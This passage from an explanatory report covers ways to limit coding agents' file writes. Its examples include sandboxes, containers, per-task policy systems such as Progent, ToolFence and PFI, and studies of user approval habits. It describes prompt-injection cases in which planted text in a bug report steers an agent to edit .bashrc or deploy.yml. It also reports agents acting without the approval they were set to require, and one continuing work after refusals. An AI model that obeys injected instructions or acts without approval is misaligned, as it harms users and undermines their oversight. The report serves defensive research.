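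The researchers built a prototype for servers written in Rust and tested it on three scenarios, each with a version in which the agent did what the user wanted and a version that went wrong. In the first scenario, the agent saved a key to `.env` and added a line to `.bashrc`, but in the bad version it put `.env` in the wrong directory. The second scenario involved the tool with hidden usage reports, and the third involved a secret key that the agent was about to publish on GitHub. The researchers recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models, then replayed the same tool calls under four kinds of protection.

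| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The second row's test used the Anthropic package that includes `srt`. It caught the misplaced `.env`, but it also blocked the line in `.bashrc` that the user had asked for. The other two failures were network leaks, which are weak evidence of how well a sandbox restricts file writes.

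These results show that the design can work, but not how often, because the researchers tested only three scenarios, which they chose themselves. The prototype also received the correct policy for each request, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could write that policy in practice. Tool developers would have to change their code, and the researchers expect the analysis to be much harder in Python and JavaScript, which many servers use. The analysis can't trace what happens after a tool calls a shell command or a database. Users would also need proof that a remote server is running the same code that was analyzed.

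### What a sandbox costs

Inside a sandbox, a package manager can't save downloads in the user's home directory, and a build can't update a shared cache. Tests that need an internet service fail too. The model may then make several calls looking for a fault in the code when the sandbox caused the error.

In Codex, the agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox. Claude can make a similar request in Claude Code unless the user has turned on strict sandbox mode. If Ana agrees, the command and everything it starts run with her full access. If she approves `setup_dev.py` because it needs to write to one file in her home directory, it can also write to every other file there.

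Ana can avoid repeated requests by adding another writable root or by writing a rule that lets certain commands run outside the sandbox. For file writes, a narrow writable root is usually safer, although OpenAI says rules are often a better fit than broadly expanding access. If installing packages fails because the cache is read-only, adding the cache directory lets every command write to that directory. A rule for the install command would let it write to any file Ana can, and installing a package can run code that a stranger wrote.

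The writable root has to be narrow. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings the company uses internally, in which `~/development` is a writable root and full-access mode is unavailable. Such a broad root means fewer approval prompts for its programmers, but an agent working on one project could damage any other project in that directory.

The delay is small by comparison. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, measured 50 milliseconds per call for bubblewrap, 110 for Seatbelt and 164 for a Windows sandbox called MXC. At those rates, sandboxing 300 calls would add 15 to 49 seconds to a session.

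A more serious limitation is that the sandbox, like any project-only limit, doesn't protect files inside a writable root. A script could still empty `cart.py` or delete all of `src`, and Ana would need Git or a way to hold changes for review to undo the damage.

A file changed by a sandboxed command can also cause harm later, when a program outside the sandbox uses it. If a sandboxed command adds a line to the shop's `Makefile`, that line runs with Ana's full access when she next types `make` in her own terminal.

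### Containers and external sandboxes

Ana could instead run the whole agent in a container, a set of processes with their own view of files, processes and other resources. She would give it the shop's directory and little else. The same limit would then apply to shell commands, file tools, hooks and local MCP servers, so she wouldn't have to keep separate sets of rules in agreement. If the setup script changed `.bashrc`, it would change only the container's copy. Anthropic advises using `bypassPermissions` mode only in an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine.

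Containers share the host's kernel, as a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) explains, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. Vaughan (2026) argues in *Docker Sandboxes for Codex CLI* that a container therefore isn't a security boundary, and cites a 2024 escape known as Leaky Vessels. The same objection applies to bubblewrap, Landlock and Seatbelt, which also depend on the host's kernel. Docker's sandboxes for agents use small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break through the layer that separates the virtual machine from the host.

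Anything Ana puts inside the container is still exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access in a container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including the credentials Codex uses. Users may have to grant full access because some containers block features that Codex's own Linux sandbox needs.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes running the agent outside the container. Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi runs on the user's machine as usual, but sends its commands to a separate Linux system that can access only the folders the user has mounted. Willison's team preferred this to running the agent inside the container because the agent can't modify itself or its surroundings, and the boundary is easier to audit. Their three prototypes use Apple's containers, a virtual machine based on a Microsoft project, and an emulator that runs in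 Node.js.

Each folder can be read-only or writable. Ana could mount `src` and `tests` as writable and leave out `.env`, so no command could read or change that file. By default the sandbox has no network access. If she allows certain hosts, a proxy can add access keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never handles the keys. Willison thinks this protection matters most for people who use small or local models, because those models make more mistakes and are easier to trick, and the sandbox doesn't depend on their judgement.

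The arrangement works only if all of the agent's tools use the sandbox. Willison's command for Pi turns off the agent's built-in tools, which would otherwise act directly on the user's machine. An MCP server that Ana had connected separately would still be outside the sandbox.

Isolation also separates the agent from the environment it is supposed to work in. The simplest of Willison's prototypes runs a small Linux system on an emulated 32-bit processor, so Ana would have to install Python and the shop's packages there, and her tests would run more slowly. A program that works only on macOS or Windows wouldn't run at all. Adam and colleagues object more broadly that containers and virtual machines confine useful effects along with harmful ones. If Ana wants the agent to change a file in her home directory, she has to mount the file or copy the change out herself.

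## Can the limits be set separately for each task?

Ana's allow rules cover `src` and `tests` because most of her requests concern the shop's code. Suppose she asks the agent to fix the cart on Monday and publish a new version on a different server on Tuesday.

| Task | Files the agent has to change |
|---|---|
| Fix the cart (*S*₁) | `src/cart.py`, `tests/test_cart.py` |
| Publish the release (*S*₂) | `CHANGELOG.md`, `pyproject.toml`, `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` |

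A fixed rule that lets the agent finish both tasks has to allow writes to everything in *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂, so an agent working on the cart could also rewrite the publishing commands. A fixed rule that gives neither task more access than it needs can allow writes only to *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂, which is empty.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, make the same point about agents in general. In their system, also called Progent, a language model writes a separate policy for each request, and ordinary code enforces it.

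### How a Progent rule works

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule has an effect (`allow` or `forbid`), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback that replaces a blocked call. Conditions can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, check a list's length, or match text against a pattern. They can be combined with `and`, `or` and `not`. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold.

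A policy for Monday's task might look like this, in notation close to the published grammar:

```text
forbid Write when { file_path match "/\.env$" },
    fallback request user inspection

allow Write when { file_path in
    ["/home/ana/shop/src/cart.py",
     "/home/ana/shop/tests/test_cart.py"] }

allow Bash when { command == "pytest tests/test_cart.py" }
```

(The grammar gives every rule a fallback, but the checking procedure only ever uses the ones on forbid rules, so the allow rules here leave it out.)

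When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks that tool's rules, starting with the forbid rules, and follows the first one that applies. If none applies, it blocks the call. Suppose the agent makes two calls, the second because it followed instructions in a stranger's bug report.

1. `Write` to `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.py`. The forbid rule doesn't apply, because the path doesn't end in `/.env`. The path is in the allow rule's list, so the write goes ahead.
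2. `Write` to `/home/ana/.bashrc`. Neither `Write` rule applies, so Progent blocks the call and uses its default fallback.

A fallback can end the session, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. The default is an error message that gives the reason and asks the agent to continue the user's task with other tools or arguments. This blocks the injected step but still lets the agent finish the cart.

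Progent's conditions test only the text of an argument, so the harness still has to resolve the path before Progent checks it, especially if a condition uses a pattern instead of a list of exact paths.

Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers, but the proxy can't check tools built into the harness, such as Claude Code's `Write`. The harness's developer has to add Progent to its code to cover those tools.

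### Who writes the policy

People write the rules that should hold for every task, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies. An employer, a developer and a user can each supply one, in that order of priority. Progent checks the generic policies first and uses the task's policy only for calls they don't decide. Ana's rule for `.env` belongs in a generic policy, where no task policy can override it.

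An allow rule in a generic policy takes precedence in the same way. If Ana put `allow Write` there, the limits for each task would never apply to `Write`. Shi and colleagues' algorithm also lets a task policy allow any call that the generic policy doesn't mention. Their claim that the combined policy can't allow more than the generic policy alone therefore holds only for calls that the generic policy explicitly forbids.

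A model writes the task's policy from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads anything else, so a bug report can't influence this first version unless Ana pastes it into her request.

The first version may turn out to be wrong. The agent might discover that the cart gets its prices from `src/pricing.py`, which also needs a fix. Progent handles this in three steps:

1. A model looks at the request and the latest tool call and decides whether the policy may need an update. It doesn't see the call's result, which might contain planted instructions.
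2. If an update may be needed, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions about formulas, compares the new policy with the old one.

The solver checks whether the new policy *P*′ allows only calls that the old policy *P* already allowed. Formally, this is *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. If so, the update is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Adding `src/pricing.py` to the list is an expansion, and so is replacing `tests/test_cart.py` with it, even though the list stays the same length.

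The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow between approvals, whatever the model proposes. If the bug report tricked the model into adding `.bashrc`, the solver would classify the update as an expansion. Progent could then ask Ana to approve it, or refuse it if she had chosen to block all expansions.

### How well Progent worked

Shi and colleagues mainly tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%.

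Every expansion in these runs was approved automatically to imitate a careless user, so the low rates don't depend on careful review. The AgentDojo rate was 2.5% with the first policy and no updates. It was zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, though the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions. Many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly enough for a model to write a tight policy at the start. Programming tasks might well need more expansions, because a request such as "fix the cart" doesn't specify which files to change.

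Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust stopped all of them.

### Checking where a path came from

Progent's conditions test an argument's value. *ToolFence* describes a system that can also test its source. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, a model compiles the user's request into a list of permissions, and each permission treats every argument in one of three ways. Here is how they would work for a file path:

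| Treatment | Request | Paths the check accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | "Fix the total in `src/cart.py`" | Only `src/cart.py` |
| Derived | "Run the tests and fix the file the error names" | Any path that appears in the test tool's output from this session |
| Free | "Save your notes wherever you like" | Any path |

Ordinary code then checks each call. The tool must match a permission, each argument must have the required value or source, and the permission must have uses left. An agent that edits `cart.py` repeatedly between test runs would need a permission with several uses.

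If no permission covers a call, a separate model decides whether the task needs a new permission. It is instructed to refuse a sensitive argument that the agent made up. *ToolFence* counts file paths as sensitive, so this rule could block ordinary programming. For example, an agent that needs a new module might name it `src/discounts.py`, a path that came from neither the user nor a tool.

Checking where a path came from catches some writes that a path rule misses. Suppose Ana allows edits anywhere in the shop, and the bug report contains an instruction to change `deploy.yml`. The path rule permits the write because the file is in the shop. A permission limited to paths from the test output blocks it, unless that output also contains `deploy.yml`.

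That exception can matter a lot, because a directory listing used as the named source may include `.env`. None of the three treatments can express "any file under `src`", so Ana would still want a path rule. She could require a path to come from the test output and also to lie in `src`.

In the system's own tests on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, 5.1% of attacks succeeded against the full system and 24.0% succeeded without the source checks on arguments. Removing the model that grants new permissions barely changed the attack success rate, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. A fixed list drawn up at the start evidently left out steps that the tasks needed.

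In a separate test, five of 285 unauthorised calls got through, all from one task in which the request itself listed the attacker's account number as the new landlord's. Ana would create the same weakness by pasting the bug report into her request, because any path in the report would then be treated as coming from her.

### Following outside content through a session

Two other systems track whether untrusted content has reached the agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which adapts mandatory access control, where a central policy sets limits that individual programs can't change. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are private or unverified. It builds a graph of how information moves between tools and agents,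 and each rule describes a path through that graph.

One SEAgent rule blocks any write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has received unverified content from outside. If Ana's agent read the bug report on the web and `Write` were labeled moderately sensitive, the rule would block the write to `.bashrc`. It would also block the fix to `cart.py`, since both calls use the same tool. SEAgent's rules can match arguments too, so Ana could limit this rule to writes outside `src`. She would need rules covering every call she wanted to block, because SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches.

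*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes PFI, a system that keeps untrusted content away from the model that makes the important decisions. PFI splits the agent in two. The trusted agent can use every tool but receives only a label, such as `#DATA0`, in place of untrusted text. To get information from that text, it queries an untrusted agent with few or no permissions, and PFI replaces the answer with another label.

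When the trusted agent uses a label in a sensitive call, PFI shows the user the hidden value, its origin and the call that would use it. If the bug report supplied the path for a write, Ana would see both the path, `/home/ana/.bashrc`, and its source. PFI also asks her before the trusted agent follows any instructions found in untrusted text.

By default, PFI treats every tool result as untrusted. In a coding session, that default would hide even `cart.py` from the trusted agent, so Ana would have to mark her own project files as trusted. Files from a stranger's repository would be harder to classify, because the agent has to read them closely to edit them and any of them might contain planted instructions.

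### Attack rates and completed tasks

All four systems block most or all of the attacks in their main tests, but they differ in how much ordinary work they prevent. Each cell below gives the rate without the defence, then the rate with it.

| System and model | Benchmark | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| ToolFence, GPT-4.1 mini | AgentDojo | 22.3% → 0% | 74.5% → 72.3% |
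| ToolFence, Qwen3-Max | AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-Max | AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo; API-Bank for completion | 39.1% → 0% | 73.0% → 68.3% |
| PFI, GPT-4o | Modified AgentDojo | 81.4% → 0% | 81.4% → 61.9% |
| PFI, GPT-4o | AgentBench OS | 100% → 0% | 89.5% → 68.4% |

The completion figures for Progent come from *NOMOS* (2026), which quotes them from an earlier version of the Progent paper.

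The attack rates don't all measure the same thing. Kim and colleagues count the share of tasks in which any attack worked, which makes the rates without a defence look higher. They also count an attack as stopped if PFI showed an alert, since the user might refuse. PFI's attack rates of zero therefore depend on Ana reading each alert and choosing correctly. PFI raised about 1.5 alerts per task on AgentDojo and 1.05 on AgentBench OS, compared with 4.1 and 1.8 for an agent that asked before every call.

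SEAgent's two results come from different benchmarks. Rules that also stopped legitimate tasks on AgentDojo could easily achieve the zero there, and the API-Bank results can't rule this out. On API-Bank, the drop in accuracy was uneven. For tasks that needed two tools, the share of correct tool calls fell from 74% to 50% in the test that included SEAgent's memory component, and from 79% to 71% in a different version of the test without it.

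AgentLAB was the hardest test for ToolFence. Its attacks spread instructions over several records, so a harmful step looks like a normal part of the job by the time the agent reaches it. The model that grants new permissions sometimes approved overly broad ones.

PFI also slows the agent down because it has to query the untrusted agent. The average task took 63% longer on AgentDojo and more than three times as long on AgentBench OS. With ToolFence, a test of 200 AgentDojo cases took 63% longer.

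### How much of this concerns files?

Very little of this evidence concerns files on a programmer's computer. *ToolFence* sorts AgentDojo's 629 combinations of task and attack by the tools they need. In 524 of them, the attack requires a tool that the task doesn't use, so a good list of tool names could stop it. In 85, the attack uses the task's own tools with different arguments, as when a legitimate `Write` goes to the wrong path. (The other 20 fit neither group.)

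Of those 85 cases, 42 are from banking. Only 18 are from the office tasks, which include email, calendars and a cloud drive, so at most about 18 could involve a write to the wrong file.

PFI's test on AgentBench OS is much closer to Ana's situation. The agent works through a shell, every task touches at least one file, and the attacker plants text in file names, directory names and file contents. But the test has only 19 tasks, of which GPT-4o completed 17 without PFI and 13 with it.

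*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) adapts Progent to coding agents and includes 200 file-management cases, such as deleting a file that doesn't belong in a package. But the researchers wrote the policy for each type of task by hand, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would have chosen the right files.

### Limits for one task on the programs it runs

All four systems check tool calls, so they have the same trouble with shell commands as a harness's own path rules do. For example, Progent can't limit which files the `pytest` command in the example policy changes.

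*AgentBouncer* (2026) applies the task's limits when a program asks the operating system for a file. A model receives the agent's task, the current tool call and the requested access, such as opening or deleting a file. It judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is harmful. If Ana's agent ran `setup_dev.py` while fixing the cart, the model would judge the attempt to write to `.bashrc`. If an access looks harmless but it isn't clear whether it's necessary, the model is instructed to allow it.

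This makes each decision depend on a model's judgement, which Progent was designed to avoid. A model could instead write operating-system rules in advance. In *ActPlane* (2026), agents translated 607 written policies into such rules. All of them compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. However, most of the resulting clauses only report an action, while 29% block it.

### When the model writes the wrong policy

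The main objection to having a model write the policies is that it can make mistakes. It might read "fix the cart" as permission to edit the whole shop, or leave the test file out of the policy. *ToolGuardian* (2026) says of its own rule-based checks that "determinism is not the same as correctness". The same applies here, because the check that follows is exact but enforces whatever the model wrote.

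Shi and colleagues reply that the model writes the first policy from trusted text alone, and that the solver catches any later expansion. This works well against prompt injection but does less about honest mistakes, because the solver compares each policy only with the one before it. If the first policy allowed every file in Ana's home directory, later updates could keep that permission without anyone approving it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that is too broad, and they offer optional human review of the first policy.

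Models now make few mistakes in the form of an access policy, but more in its meaning. In *Reparo* (2026), 99–100% of the policies that models wrote were valid once a checker had pointed out errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a deliberately basic baseline in which a model wrote each policy in one attempt. Of the policies meant to deny an action, 62.5% had incorrect deny rules. Where access should have depended on ownership, 60% of the policies omitted that condition. A typical mistake was to turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, much as a model might turn "the cart" into any file in `src`. These rates don't carry over to Progent, because the baseline was so basic and the policies weren't about file paths.

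*Ajar* (2026) found that Progent's policies allowed every call a task required in 70 of 92 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 64 of 92 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The policies also allowed some calls the tasks didn't need. Preventing policy updates increased this excess by more than half with Sonnet 5 and by about a quarter with Haiku 4.5, which suggests that much of the benefit of updates comes from narrowing the initial policy.

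*NOMOS* reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open-weight model as both agent and policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but task completion without attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. That is a much larger drop than the three points in the original test, though it was measured on only 16 tasks. A weaker policy writer could explain both the larger drop and why more attacks succeeded than in the original test.

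The policy also depends on the model receiving the user's original request. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) found that when Progent generated its policy from a summary of the conversation instead, injected attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence. A harness that condenses long sessions should store the original request separately and generate the policy from it.

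*ActGov* (2026) uses a model only to propose rules, which go through formal checks and an administrator's review before deployment. These steps should catch more mistakes, but they suit rules shared by many tasks better than rules for a single task. If Ana had to review a complete policy before each small fix, writing the list of files herself might be no more work.

A more practical safeguard is to let the generated policy only narrow a fixed one. The harness should permit a write only if both Ana's fixed rules and the model's policy allow it. If the model mistakenly allowed the whole shop on Monday, Ana's deny rule would still protect `.env`, but `deploy.yml` would be exposed if her rules had to allow it for Tuesday's release. If the model's policy omitted `tests/test_cart.py`, the agent would have to ask for access or leave the test unwritten.

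## How carefully do people check what they approve?

When no rule settles whether a write may go ahead, the harness can ask Ana. She can judge the text the agent wants to write and whether she wants the change at all, neither of which a path rule checks. A rule that allows writes to `src` would let the agent fill `cart.py` with placeholder code, but Ana would notice if she read the change. If the agent proposes a new line in `deploy.yml`, the path doesn't show whether the line belongs to her release or came from a stranger's bug report, but Ana knows what she asked for.

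A user's approval protects the files only if the prompt shows what the action will do and she reads it. She also has to notice what her answer allows, since some answers approve later actions she hasn't seen.

### What the prompt shows

For a call to `Edit` or `Write`, the harness has the path and the new text, so it can show Ana the exact change. For a shell command, it has only the command, so a prompt for `python3 tools/setup_dev.py` wouldn't mention `.env` or `.bashrc`. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts like this among the causes in their 290 reports.

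More informative prompts seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions about an agent that handled email, documents or purchases. Half of the proposed actions broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
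|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Two-thirds of the unsafe actions looked harmless unless the reviewer connected them with an earlier step. A file write can look harmless for the same reason. Suppose the agent reads the payment key in `.env` and later writes it into `src/config.py`, which Ana publishes on GitHub. She allows writes to that path, and the key appears in the proposed change as just a string of characters. The problem would be obvious if the approval prompt showed that the string came from `.env`.

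The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain than the table suggests. After adjustment, volunteers who saw it approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions than those who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Most of the improvement came simply from giving people more information. But at the median speeds, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the combined effect.

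### What one answer grants

An approval can cover a single call, the rest of the session, or every matching call from then on. The table compares the options in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code with those that Mintlify, a documentation host, lists for Codex.

| Answer | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | This call | This operation |
| Approve for the session | File changes, until the session ends | Identical operations, until Codex restarts |
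| Approve and save a rule | Matching shell commands anywhere in the repository, in later sessions too | Similar commands, in later sessions too |

For file edits, Codex remembers each approved file by its absolute path. If Ana approves changes to `cart.py` for the session, that approval doesn't cover `.env`.

Saved rules for commands can be much broader. In the Codex example from Zhong and colleagues, a request to change one word in one file came with an offer not to ask again for `sed -i`. As OpenAI's *Rules* explains, a Codex rule matches the start of a command and controls whether that command can run outside the sandbox. Here is what a rule that allows `sed -i` would cover:

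```bash
sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo                  # the edit in the prompt
sed -i 's/live_key/test_key/' /home/ana/shop/.env   # changes the payment key
sed -i '1d' /home/ana/.bashrc                       # deletes the first line
```

The rule checks the start of the command, but the file's name comes at the end, so the rule doesn't check it. This is like approving a tool by name, except that the rule names a command. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise prefixes such as `cargo test` over broad ones such as `python`, and warns that broad rules often remove the boundary they are supposed to work within.

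Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything that approval would allow. For `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the option reads `npm test *`, where the star stands for any further text. But the agent may be able to change what the command does by editing `package.json`, which defines the project's test script. If a user gives lasting approval to a compound command, Claude Code can save up to five rules from that one answer.

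Broad rules are common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version in June 2026 had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic also says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice. It doesn't make clear whether those percentages are of all users or only of users with rules, so the two groups together could be about half of users or about a quarter.

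An approval can also be hard to withdraw. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

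An agent may act without asking even when it is set to require approval. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking, and Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They conclude that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that users can't inspect or control.

### A survey of 203 developers

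The most detailed evidence on developers' approval habits comes from a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Over five weeks in August and September 2026, the researchers recruited current users of coding agents, some through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and others through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive six dollars.

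Paid online surveys attract careless answers and bots, so the researchers screened heavily. Of 583 submissions, they removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, failed an attention check or had other disqualifying faults. They then removed 251 completed in less than 13 minutes, all from the social media group. After inspecting 38 suspicious responses by hand, they removed seven more, which left 203. The 13-minute minimum removed about two-thirds of the social media responses that had passed the earlier checks, and some of those may have been genuine. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so the screening is less likely to have produced them.

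The 203 developers in the survey reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these, 130 (64%) did so often or very often for at least one type. The table shows how that share varied.

| Developers | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
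| Knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no such incident or concern | 20 of 46 (43%) |

The difference between careful code reviewers and the rest was not statistically significant. Ana might therefore read every line of `cart.py` before she commits it and still approve the agent's commands after barely reading them. She reviews code once the work is finished and she can read the change, whereas an approval prompt interrupts her and she has to predict what a command will do.

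Surprisingly, people who knew of incidents were less careful. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. The survey can't show which came first, and some people may have learned of a danger from their own careless approval. The result doesn't support the idea that warning people about agents will make them read prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven action types.

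At least two of the seven types involve writes: running destructive or privileged commands, and changing deployment, infrastructure, database or production configurations, which would include Ana's `deploy.yml`. Across the seven types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The headline figure of 64% is higher because it counts anyone who was lax about at least one type, including a developer who checks every write but approves web requests without checking them.

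Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, less often approved four types of action without close review: configuration changes, destructive or privileged commands, access to secrets, and access to personal or confidential data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. People who inspect diffs may instead be more cautious, though a general habit of careful code review wasn't linked to the same difference. The researchers tested 76 combinations of review practice and action type, and only six were significant after correction. In one, people who consulted documentation were less careful about access to secrets, which is hard to explain.

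All of these figures are self-reported, so people may have misremembered their habits or described them too favourably. The survey also didn't ask which actions they had approved in advance through saved rules. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, so the 64% doesn't measure how many of those approvals were mistakes.

Even if Ana reads a change, she may not be able to judge it. In the same survey, 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

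### How practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked more directly what people do when a prompt appears. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then used the findings to write a survey. They recruited through professional contacts and social media and did not pay participants. Of the 115 people who completed the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

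| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The shares add up to well over 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. This tendency to pay less attention to prompts after answering many of them is called approval fatigue.

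In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. For deletion, 69.2% said they were less likely to give permission than for other requests, and 23.4% said they would never give it. These answers suggest that figures for all prompts together may understate how carefully people check writes. However, the answers are self-reported, so the actual difference between writes and other requests could be smaller.

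Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. According to Salerno and colleagues, an interview study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (FAccT 2026) identified four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Someone who pays little attention to approval prompts may still supervise the agent in another way. In the practitioner survey, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents as they worked, and 52.3% checked the result afterwards. Checking afterwards works well for changes to `cart.py`, but it may be too late if the agent has overwritten a key in `.env`.

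Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If Ana has clicked "yes" to 20 edits while rushing to meet a deadline, that doesn't mean she wants the harness to approve the next 20 for her. Anthropic describes a similar mistake by its automatic reviewer, which sometimes treated approval of an earlier action as consent to a later one.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If Ana refuses a write to `.env`, she may mean that the agent should use another file, or that it should not touch the shop's passwords at all. Claude Code lets her attach a comment to her refusal and passes the comment to the model as the reason. That makes her meaning clearer, but only a deny rule would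 enforce it on later calls.

### How often people say yes

Logs avoid the problem of self-reporting. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's article on the design of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. Suppose a share *h* of requests are harmful. Users refuse a share *c* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The overall refusal rate is then

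*r* = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*.

Anthropic's figure gives a refusal rate of *r* = 3%, which is consistent with both perfect and poor review. If 3% of requests were harmful and users refused exactly those, they would be perfect reviewers. But if 1% were harmful, users could catch only 13.6% of them, refuse 2.9% of the harmless requests for other reasons, and still refuse about 3% of all requests.

People also refuse for other reasons. When Wu and colleagues asked developers to choose their reasons for intervening in an agent's work, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Fewer said it was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%).

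Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This shows that people don't automatically approve everything. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a request to run the tests, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't reflect attention alone.

### Tests with actions people should refuse

Anthropic paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, but the decline fits what practitioners say about fatigue.

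The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Ana would. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Even so, the rate is so low that the bias would have to be large for manual review to be reliable. The test involved commands, so it didn't measure how people respond to proposed file changes.

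People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which involved everyday tasks and people from outside the software industry. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. They still allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

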